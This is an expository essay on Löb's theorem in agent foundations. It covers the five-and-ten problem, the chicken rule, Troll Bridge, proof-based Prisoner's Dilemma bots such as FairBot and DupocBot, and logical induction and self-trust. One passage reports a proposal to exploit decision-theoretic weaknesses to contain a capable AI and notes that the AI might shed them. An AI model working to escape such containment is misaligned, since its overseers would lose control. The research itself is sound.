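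It also matters that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself. If it looked for a proof that the sentence is consistent with its model of the world, it would never find one, because such a proof would also show that its own theory is consistent.

Most engineers would have the car estimate an arrival time for each route from distance and traffic, and take the faster one. This works because the estimate for the fast route doesn't depend on whether the car will take it. The planner in the example goes wrong because it treats a prediction about its own choice as information about the road.

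### Acting against a proof about oneself

The usual fix keeps the agent's model of itself and adds one step to its program. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks, for each available action, whether T proves that the agent won't take it. If T proves this for some action, the agent takes that action immediately. Vladimir Nesov proposed this step for the agent that *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes, and it became known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

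If T is sound, the agent never takes an action because T proved it wouldn't. If T proved "the agent doesn't take 10", the agent would take 10, and T would have proved something false. So T proves no such sentence. This blocks the spurious proof, because if T proved both "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10", it would also prove that the agent doesn't take 10. So when T can prove each action's true payoff from the world's code, it proves no other payoff, and the agent takes the $10.

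The chicken rule works only if T accurately describes the running program. Suppose T describes an earlier version, which takes the $10. T can prove "the agent doesn't take $5" by tracing that version's run. The running agent finds this proof, applies the rule and takes the $5.

The agent also needs a way to find the relevant proofs. Nesov's agent has an oracle, but an ordinary computer can only search for proofs up to some length. An honest proof and a spurious proof about the same action combine into a proof that the agent doesn't take that action, which is a little longer than the two together. So the search for proofs about the agent's own choice has to cover proofs more than twice as long as the search for payoffs does.

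Benson-Tilsen gets the same protection from the order in which the agent checks for proofs. For every action, the agent first checks whether PA proves that the action yields an impossibly high payoff. PA could prove this only if it also proved that the agent won't take the action, but the agent would then take it, contradicting PA. Benson-Tilsen proves that for agents of this simple kind, starting with the highest payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice in every world.

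Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and gives the example of a predictor that has scanned an agent's brain. One might prove from the scans that the predictor expects the agent to take 5, without first proving anything about the agent's choice. Supposing that the agent takes 10 then leads to a contradiction, because an accurate predictor would have expected 10.

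This is less of a problem for the agent. If the agent could complete that argument in T, it would have a proof that it doesn't take 10, and it would take 10. The objection is a bigger problem for an outside observer, who knows that the agent takes 5, wants to say what would have happened otherwise, and gets no help from the chicken rule.

Another possible repair is to leave the agent's source code out of its axioms, so that T can't derive what the agent will do with a proof. According to the discussion under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the drawback is a strict boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent behind such a boundary can't recognize a copy of its own program or reason about a machine that predicts it.

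Giving the agent a little doubt about its hardware doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it imagines going right, it therefore imagines being damaged and expects bad results. If it goes left for that reason, it hasn't learned anything about the path on the right.

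### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule prevents one kind of self-fulfilling proof and makes another possible. Sam Eisenstat found the example, which *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a river. If it wades through the stream, it gets 0. If it crosses the bridge safely, it gets +10. But a troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and then the agent gets −10. In the logical version, "for a bad reason" means that the agent's theory T is inconsistent, so the payoffs are:

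| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and T is consistent | +10 |
| The agent wades through the stream | 0 |
| The agent crosses and T is inconsistent | −10 |

Suppose an agent crosses if T proves that crossing yields +10, and otherwise wades. This is the simplified agent from *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, with different payoffs. Its program already makes it follow the chicken rule for crossing. If T proved that the agent doesn't cross, T would also prove every claim about what happens if it crosses, including that crossing yields +10, so the agent would cross.

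Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". T can prove B as follows:

1. Suppose T proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T proves that crossing yields +10, so T proves this too.
3. The agent can't get both −10 and +10, so T proves that it doesn't cross.
4. T can also confirm that the proof in step 2 exists, and that the agent crosses when it does. So T proves that the agent crosses.
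5. T is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if T proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves B.

*Troll Bridge* skips step 4, which a commenter filled in. If T is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields +10, so the agent wades through the stream and gets 0.

Because of the chicken rule, T can't prove that the agent stays off the bridge, so T has models in which the agent crosses. In all of those models T is inconsistent, because the agent crosses only after finding a proof that doesn't exist if T is consistent. So B correctly describes every case of crossing that T allows, whereas S held only because the agent refused to cross.

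*Troll Bridge* argues that the agent nevertheless reasons badly. If T is consistent, the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge, and the agent expects an explosion only because of a circular argument. It reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. The post compares this to a well-known puzzle in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is harmless in the puzzle, so refusing to smoke doesn't prevent cancer.

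In the comments, the post's author gives a chess analogy. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because the player thinks that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the next few moves. After some debate, the author concedes that a foolish-looking move can be evidence that later moves will be foolish. The author maintains that rejecting the move is still a mistake if it looks foolish only because of the later mistakes the player expects to follow it.

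The other view is that the agent is right to be careful. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that T is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* accepts this defence of the decision but criticizes the reasoning behind it. One commenter defends the reasoning too. They argue that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that T is inconsistent and expect an explosion, so the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. Another commenter agrees that an observer should draw this inference but thinks that an agent still deciding what to do should not.

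I think the refusal is correct for the agent described here. It would refuse even if nobody had found the proof of B, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent T never proves that crossing yields +10. *Troll Bridge*, however, describes an agent that can take risks. It weighs payoffs by probability, is certain of whatever it can prove, and crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this last rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so it refuses even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. It never weighs that tiny risk against the possible +10, which looks like a mistake.

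Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, treats the two problems as opposite dangers. An agent that follows a proof about its next action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one willing to act against such a proof is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Casper suggests that people might use either weakness to contain a very capable AI system, but notes that the system might not keep the weakness for long.

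### A true conditional and a forecast

If an agent takes the $5 bill, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $0" is true simply because the agent didn't take the $10 bill, regardless of what would have happened if it had. To choose well, the agent needs to predict what taking the $10 bill would cause.

The difference does no harm for the action that an agent actually takes. If T is sound, a verified plan's guarantee holds even when the plan mentions the agent, so the car does arrive at 2 p.m., as proved. But the guarantee doesn't cover the routes the car rejected, and an agent looking for the best option needs to know about those too.

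*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out a standard way to make such forecasts. The method represents the world as a set of equations, one for each variable. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, we delete that variable's equation and put the value into the others. In the five-and-ten problem, one equation makes the choice depend on the agent's proof search, and another makes the payoff equal to the bill taken. If we delete the first and set the choice to 10, the payoff is 10. Setting the choice to 5, its actual value, correctly changes nothing.

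The same method gives +10 for Troll Bridge if T is consistent, because forcing the agent across the bridge leaves T unchanged. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* locates the error in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. Deleting the equation for the choice would rule it out, but the post notes that logic has no good equivalent of this operation yet. Troll Bridge is also a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that facts about proofs could pick out the real consequences of an action. T proves that crossing yields −10 and doesn't prove the opposite, so the conjecture would count the explosion as a real consequence.

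Casper reports a proposal to let the agent's forecasts differ from what it can prove, at least while it is only imagining an action. The agent could then follow the proof of B and still expect a safe crossing, so the proof would fail. In the comments under *Troll Bridge*, the author favours learning such forecasts from experience. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect to cross this one safely too. But the agent would have to ignore some valid proofs, and nobody in the discussion gives a general rule for which ones.

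Deleting an equation is also harder when the agent's program appears in more than one place. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one box contains $1,000. The world predicts the agent's choice by running the agent's program, and a second box contains $1,000,000 if the world predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may then take the second box or both. If we replace only the final choice, the contents of the boxes stay fixed, and taking both always looks $1,000 better. An agent that reasons this way takes both and gets $1,000. If we replace the prediction as well, taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. An agent can make the second calculation only if it recognizes its own program inside the prediction, which it can't do if the designer has left its code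 out of T.

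## Two programs that prove things about each other within a length limit

In the two-box problem, the world predicts the agent by running the agent's program, and the agent has nothing to predict. When two programs can read each other's source code, each may have to predict the other. Researchers usually study this in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In the payoffs below, the first number is the payoff for the player on the left.

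| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who know nothing about each other's reasoning therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. This argument fails for programs that read each other's code before they choose, because changing one program can change what the other does.

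*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses a simple program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no program can exploit CliqueBot by defecting while it cooperates. But if somebody renames a variable in one copy, both defect. The bot that accepted only exact copies of itself as successors had the same weakness. A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written.

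### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Since PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots play each other. It seems they could both cooperate, each relying on a proof about the other, or both defect because neither finds a proof. The search also seems circular, because a proof about the first program has to mention what the second proves about the first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would find nothing and the programs would defect.

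In fact, they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who posed the chocolate problem, proved this first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A, and it proves B.
2. The first program cooperates because PA proves B, so A is true. The second cooperates because PA proves A, so B is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

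Each program therefore has the proof it needs. The argument has the same form as the one that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. The outcome depends on which action the designer makes conditional on finding a proof. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise, so Löb's theorem leads to cooperation.

The two programs can be in different programming languages and even use different theories, as long as both theories contain a common theory that is strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give the example of two FairBots that cooperate even though one uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and the other uses PA plus "PA is consistent". But to avoid exploitation, a program needs a theory that is right about its opponents, and the first FairBot's theory is wrong about some of them. If it meets a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, its theory implies that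 the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and the opponent defects.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, though it could safely gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to gain that point. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and a stronger theory proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

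The second check needs a stronger theory because of programs like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, so it can't prove that FairBot defects here. PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" can, because PA proves that DefectBot defects and, if consistent, doesn't also prove that it cooperates. With this extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

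### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot needs an oracle to tell it what PA proves. A program on an ordinary computer has to stop searching at some point and act. Critch and colleagues study two programs that look through every possible proof of up to k characters:

- **DupocBot** ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
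- **CupodBot** ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that the other program defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

The length limit k can decide the outcome even against a trivial opponent. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

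For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other and two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot seems friendlier. If the theory is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates, while DupocBot only ensures that no program exploits it. As with FairBot, the programs in each pair take the action they were designed to take if they find a proof.

These results need a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Barasz and colleagues took it for granted that their results would carry over to bounded programs with suitable parameters. Critch, in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, recalls hearing the same from several people without ever seeing a satisfactory proof, and wondering whether nobody had written one because the claim was false. Critch (2016) then proved a bounded theorem, which for these programs amounts to the following. Let p(k) be a statement about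 the number k. If T proves that

for every k above some number, □ₖp(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold beyond which T proves p(k) for every k. (The general theorem also covers budgets that grow much more slowly than k.)

The theorem has to cover a family of length limits because, for one fixed limit k, T can prove □ₖφ → φ even when φ is false. For example, T can prove, by checking every proof of up to k characters, that none of them proves "91 is prime". It therefore proves "if a proof of up to k characters shows that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime". If that implication were enough to prove that 91 is prime, T would be inconsistent. But if T could prove the implication for all k at once, it would have the ordinary □φ → φ, and Löb's original theorem would apply.

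Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds one and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for every k from the program's code. So for k above the threshold, T proves p(k), and the two programs cooperate.

### Keeping count of the characters

The proof of the bounded theorem follows the same path as Löb's, but every step now has a cost. Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about the theory:

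- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does. In tally marks, a sentence about DupocBot's budget would already use up the whole budget.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- If a proof has n characters, then a second proof, at most some fixed multiple of n in length, shows that the first is correct.

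The last assumption puts a price on the derivability condition D1, which says that whatever T proves, it can prove that it proves. With these assumptions, the argument for a budget of k can run as follows, where "short" means at most √k characters:

1. The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has a short proof. Then T can also prove that it has one, in a fixed multiple of √k characters.
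3. Together these two proofs give a proof of p(k). Its length is a larger multiple of √k, which is less than k once k is large enough.
4. So p(k) has a proof within the budget, and by the assumption of the theorem p(k) is true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if L(k) has a short proof, then p(k). That is L(k) itself, so T has proved L(k), with a single proof that covers every large k.
6. To get a proof for one particular k, T only has to fill in that number, which adds roughly log k characters. For large k the result is still short. So L(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows.

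Steps 3 and 6 depend on k being "large enough", and this is probably where the published proof has a gap. Levine lists the theorem among results that mathematicians could still improve, and asks them to establish the "internal domination" it requires before using the "repaired" argument. Levine doesn't explain the phrase, but the most natural reading is that the whole argument takes place inside T, so T must prove that one length outgrows another. A theory can fail to prove true facts of this kind, as PA does with the fast-growing function behind slow provability. For DupocBot, the comparison is between simple functions such as √k and log k, so a repair should be possible.

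Stevens had earlier raised a related worry, that the only budgets large enough might be non-standard numbers, which no real program could reach. This can't happen if T is sound, because everything a sound theory proves is true of the ordinary numbers. So if T proves that there is a threshold, some ordinary number is large enough.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that one concrete theory T can check its own proofs efficiently. They also prove the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two DupocBots, and a proof assistant has checked the results. Showing that an n-character proof exists may take a number of characters proportional to n¹⁶, whereas Critch and colleagues assumed a fixed multiple of n. The argument still works because it checks only proofs whose length is some power of log k, and for large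 k even the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k.

Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. Below the threshold, the theorem doesn't apply, and two DupocBots may well defect. The bound of n¹⁶ is little help in practice, since it is already 10³² for a proof of only 100 characters. The true figure is probably much lower. Levine suggests starting with two explicit programs and a weak theory, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Another open question is whether that k grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

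The search takes time as well as space. Critch and colleagues use an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ strings of just 20 characters. They point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that happened to try the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. But somebody would then have to supply that proof, and each new opponent may require a different one. They left open how to build two DupocBots that cooperate on an ordinary computer, and how much the bots' code can differ.

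### DupocBot against CupodBot

Löb's theorem doesn't directly settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same proof-length limit. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they should take opposite actions. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects.

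They noted that this argument isn't quite valid, because the proof checker may not treat the two actions alike. Suppose the theory represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1. A statement might then have a slightly shorter proof than the same statement with the actions swapped, and under a strict length limit, a difference of one character can determine whether a search succeeds.

Duclaux and colleagues make the argument valid by choosing a symmetrical theory. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that these symbols stand for 0 and 1 in some order. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols it contains. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another correct proof of the same length.

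Swapping the two action symbols must also swap the programs' names. A sentence about DupocBot refers to its code by a number, and the swap would leave an ordinary numeral unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the two action symbols, so that swapping them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates now succeeds if and only if CupodBot's search for a proof that DupocBot defects succeeds. If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, making both proved statements false, which is impossible in a sound theory. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This argument works for every budget, but it requires a theory with the necessary symmetry. The question remains open for theories that treat the two actions differently.

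CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, and DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Both statements are true, but each program acts as it does only because its own search found nothing, and neither can prove within its budget that the other's search finds nothing.

### A conditional that defeats its purpose

Duclaux and colleagues also correct Critch and colleagues' claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID tries to protect itself by defecting first. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and defects if it finds one. The claim seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

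For large k, DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose there is a proof, a little shorter than the budget, that DIMCID defects. Then "If I cooperate, the other program defects" follows immediately, because its first half is false. DIMCID finds the proof of this conditional and defects. So if "DIMCID defects" has a short enough proof, it is true, and by the bounded theorem, T proves it. The argument does not depend on what the other program does.

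The same kind of spurious proof appears in the five-and-ten problem. The designer wanted a program that defends itself when necessary, but this one behaves exactly like DefectBot. When it plays DupocBot, for example, both programs defect, which settles another of the open problems from 2022.

A program called CIMCIC uses a similar conditional safely. It cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". When CIMCIC finds a proof, it cooperates, so the condition holds and, if the theory is sound, the other program cooperates too. No program can therefore exploit CIMCIC. By the bounded theorem, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large, without either having to go first.

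### What it costs to prove that a search failed

If a search finds a proof well below the limit, another program can show this by writing out the proof and checking it. Two DupocBots need even less, since they are already searching for the proof that they cooperate. If a search fails, there is no proof to write out. T can still prove that the search failed, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out, but that proof may be longer than the search's budget.

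Duclaux and colleagues show that for some programs that search for proofs, any proof of what the program does must be longer than the program's search limit. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot cooperates, so T has proved something false. A sound theory can't do that, so the search fails.
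2. Because the search fails, AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true.
3. Now suppose that whenever a search of up to k characters fails, some proof of at most k characters shows what the program does as a result. Then "AntiBot defects against itself" would have such a proof, and the search would have found it. This contradicts step 1.

So AntiBot defects, and T can prove that it does, but only with a proof too long for AntiBot to find. AntiBot resembles Parikh's sentence P in this respect. It also follows a kind of chicken rule.

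AntiBot is deliberately perverse, but the difficulty also arises with programs that seem harmless, such as CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that the other program's code is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot's code is different, so no such proof exists. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own length limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate.

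The obvious proof starts from the fact that DupocBot's code differs from CupodBot's, which is easy to check in T. But to conclude that CupodTrollBot's search fails, the proof also needs the statement "if a proof of at most k characters shows that the codes are the same, then they are the same". This is a length-limited instance of the soundness schema. T can prove it for any fixed k, but perhaps not in k characters or fewer.

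A proof that some search failed is also close to a proof that T has no contradiction that can be proved within about that search's length limit. If T had a contradiction that took about k characters to prove, every sentence would have a proof of roughly that length, and no search with a slightly higher limit would fail. T proves each statement of this kind, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols takes a proof in T of at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. If DupocBot could always find the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot, about n symbols would be enough, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether they are.

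Nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69 and reduced the other nine to questions of this sort. In their main tables, they assume that the proofs don't fit within the length limit, and they label this assumption a convention.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty. A version that runs both checks in one theory with one budget cooperates with itself if a certain proof about a failed search fits within the budget, and defects if it doesn't. The original PrudentBot avoided this by using a stronger theory for the second check. Giving the second check a far larger budget than the first should also work, because a proof that goes through every string in the first search could then fit. So the claim that the 2014 results carry over "with the right parameters"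 may be correct, even though it remains open whether they do with the simplest choice of parameters.

A designer can often avoid the problem by not making the important behaviour a default. If CupodTrollBot compared the two pieces of code character by character, DupocBot could verify the comparison in a short proof and would cooperate for large k. Similarly, a program that has to predict itself can quickly prove what it will do after finding a short proof, but it may be unable to prove in time what it will do after finding none.

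### Running the other program

A program can run the other program to find out what it does, instead of searching for a proof about it. This needs no formal theory, but two programs that simulate each other this way never finish, because each simulation starts another inside it.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 layers long on average. The program in the last layer cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 1% of the time and loses an average of 0.01 points with the payoffs above. DupocBot never cooperates with DefectBot,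 but it needs a sound theory and a proof-length limit above an unknown threshold.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) examines how much this approach can achieve. Programs of Oesterheld's kind behave like players in a repeated game who remember only the other player's last move, which limits the strategies they can use. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and easier to understand than cooperation through Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues answer that proofs can be more efficient, because a program can first try to prove the few statements that would cut short a long chain of mutual prediction.

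Duclaux and colleagues regard a completed simulation as a proof by computation. A simulation can also show what a program does by default. A program that simulates CupodTrollBot against DupocBot will eventually reach the point where the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, without proving anything about consistency. But it must run the whole search to get there, which is infeasible for all but the smallest search limits.

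## An agent that trusts its later choices by probability

An agent that can't prove what its later self will do, and can't feasibly simulate it, can still estimate how well that self will do. At the two registers, writing a pair of numbers was worthwhile for any agent more than 98% sure of them, so the parent never needed a proof. If the parent is 99.9% sure that whatever pair the successor writes will be correct, it should build the successor. Whether it can reach that confidence depends on whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on that observation.

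### Where Löb's argument breaks

Suppose an agent gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and its language can mention these probabilities. The obvious replacement for □φ is "P(φ) is at least 90%". Löb's theorem would then become: if the agent can prove "if P(φ) is at least 90%, then φ", it can prove φ. The sentence "91 is prime" is a counterexample:

1. The agent can prove that 91 isn't prime, because 91 = 7 × 13.
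2. Whatever it can prove, it can also prove that it believes strongly. So it can prove that it gives "91 isn't prime" a probability of at least 99%.
3. It can prove that its probabilities for a sentence and the negation add up to 100%. So it can prove that it gives "91 is prime" at most 1%.
4. The agent can therefore refute "P(91 is prime) is at least 90%", which lets it prove "if P(91 is prime) is at least 90%, then 91 is prime".

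By the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, the agent would now have to prove that 91 is prime, which a consistent agent can't do. Step 3 makes the difference, because an agent can easily prove that a sentence has a low probability, whereas a consistent theory never proves that a sentence has no proof.

When high probability replaces provability, the original proof of Löb's theorem fails at D3, the condition that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. The counterpart of D3 would require an agent that gives a sentence at least 90% probability to be certain that it does. A more realistic condition leaves some slack, requiring the agent only to be nearly certain that it gives the sentence at least 89.9%. The slack can be any positive amount, however small. Löb's argument uses a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ". With the slack, the agent only reaches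 "if P(L) is at least 90.1%, then φ", which is weaker than L, so the argument can't continue.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

The slack is unavoidable, because an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not give every sentence a consistent probability. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is below 30%". If P(G) is below 30%, the agent knows this, so it knows G is true and should give it 100%. If P(G) is 30% or more, the agent knows G is false and should give it 0%.

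Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced. By Tarski's theorem, the agent's language can't contain its own truth predicate, but Christiano and his co-authors showed that it can contain its own probability function, provided that the agent knows its probabilities only to within any margin above zero. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

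if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The P inside the brackets is a symbol in the agent's own language. The others stand for the probabilities that the agent really assigns.

Under this principle, P(G) can be exactly 30%. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and also between any closer bounds on either side of 30%. But it doesn't know which side of 30% the value falls on, and gives a 30% probability to "P(G) is below 30%". If the principle used ≤ instead of <, we could set both a and b to 30%, and the agent would know the value exactly again.

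Such an agent can still be certain of something false. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) is below 100%":

1. Suppose P(H) is below 100%. Then it is also below some fraction b that is less than 100%.
2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(H) is below b, and therefore certain of H.
3. So P(H) is 100%, which contradicts step 1.

P(H) must therefore be 100%, which makes H false, although the agent is certain of it. The agent is also certain that P(H) is above 99%, above 99.9%, and so on for every fraction below 100%. Yet it assigns 0% probability to the general claim that P(H) is above all of these fractions, because that claim contradicts H. Weaver's assistant had a similar gap between proving every instance and proving the general claim.

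The proof that such probabilities exist doesn't show how to calculate them. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky warns that the result doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle, which would take a version that a computer can run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses Christiano's follow-up question of whether a formula could define probabilities that are reflective about that same formula. "Limit-computable" means that a program can keep revising its estimate of each probability until it settles on the right value, but nobody can tell in general when it has settled.

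### A market in unproved sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer can run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a separate, slow process lists theorems one by one. The reasoner has to make good guesses before the theorems are listed. For example, if nobody has a fast way to predict far-off digits of π, it should give a probability of about 10% to "this digit is a 7".

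The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. Traders may buy and sell at these prices using any strategy that can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The market is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

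Suppose a slow program only outputs even numbers, but the market keeps pricing "tomorrow's output is odd" at 40 cents. A trader can sell these shares every day and keep the 40 cents, because the shares never pay out. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so the price in a logical inductor has to fall towards zero. The market learns the pattern even if it can't yet run the program on those inputs.

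Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many other good properties follow from the same condition. One is the self-trust theorem, which relates the market's current prices to its own later prices. The theorem covers a sequence of sentences, one for each day n. Roughly, if φ is the sentence for day n, the market's day-n price for φ, conditional on the price of φ being above 95 cents on day 2n, is at least 95 cents, with an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

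At the registers, the parent got stuck because it couldn't go from "the successor has a proof" to "the pair is acceptable". The self-trust theorem allows a similar step for probabilities, from "my later self will be 95% sure" to "this is about 95% likely". The later self may know things the present self doesn't, and the present self doesn't have to check its reasoning. If the market gives a high later price a probability near zero, as with "91 is prime", the theorem doesn't constrain the market, because the exact statement multiplies both sides by that probability and both are then close to zero.

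All of this holds only in the long run. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with random numbers, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a billion days. So the condition guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. A parent that has to decide on day 5,000 whether to build a successor can't tell from the self-trust theorem whether its trust is justified yet. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

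### Ten days of trust

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, but a designer can build an agent around one. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1 every day, and a known formula turns the whole infinite sequence of choices into a payoff. Each day the agent picks the action that the inductor's probabilities favour. A limited tiling result holds for this agent over any fixed number of days, say ten, and against any rival method of choosing that is quick to compute. In the long run, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting the rival choose for the next ten days, even when that gain is measured against the small part of the payoff that those days can still affect.

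The proof assumes that the agent values "I will choose" as highly as the best particular choice, even after ten days in which the rival was in control. This is a strong assumption, because the agent has little experience judging situations that its own choices never lead to, and even less experience rewriting its own code.

The result also covers only rivals whose actions the agent can work out in advance, so those actions can't depend on the agent's own future prices. It therefore doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle that a parent shouldn't have to predict its successor. A later self that has forgotten something is also a problem, because the present self can no longer rely on its opinion.

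The proof works for any fixed number of days, not only ten, but it doesn't allow the number to keep growing. Each extra day relies on another approximate equality between prices, and new equalities may be added before the earlier ones have become accurate. An agent might be sure that digging for a thousand days would finish a tunnel and still not start, because it isn't sure enough that it would keep digging on each of those days.

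Because the agent knows the payoff formula, it can calculate what the action it didn't take would have earned. It therefore takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and learns to cross the troll's bridge. For the same reason, it takes both boxes in the two-box problem.

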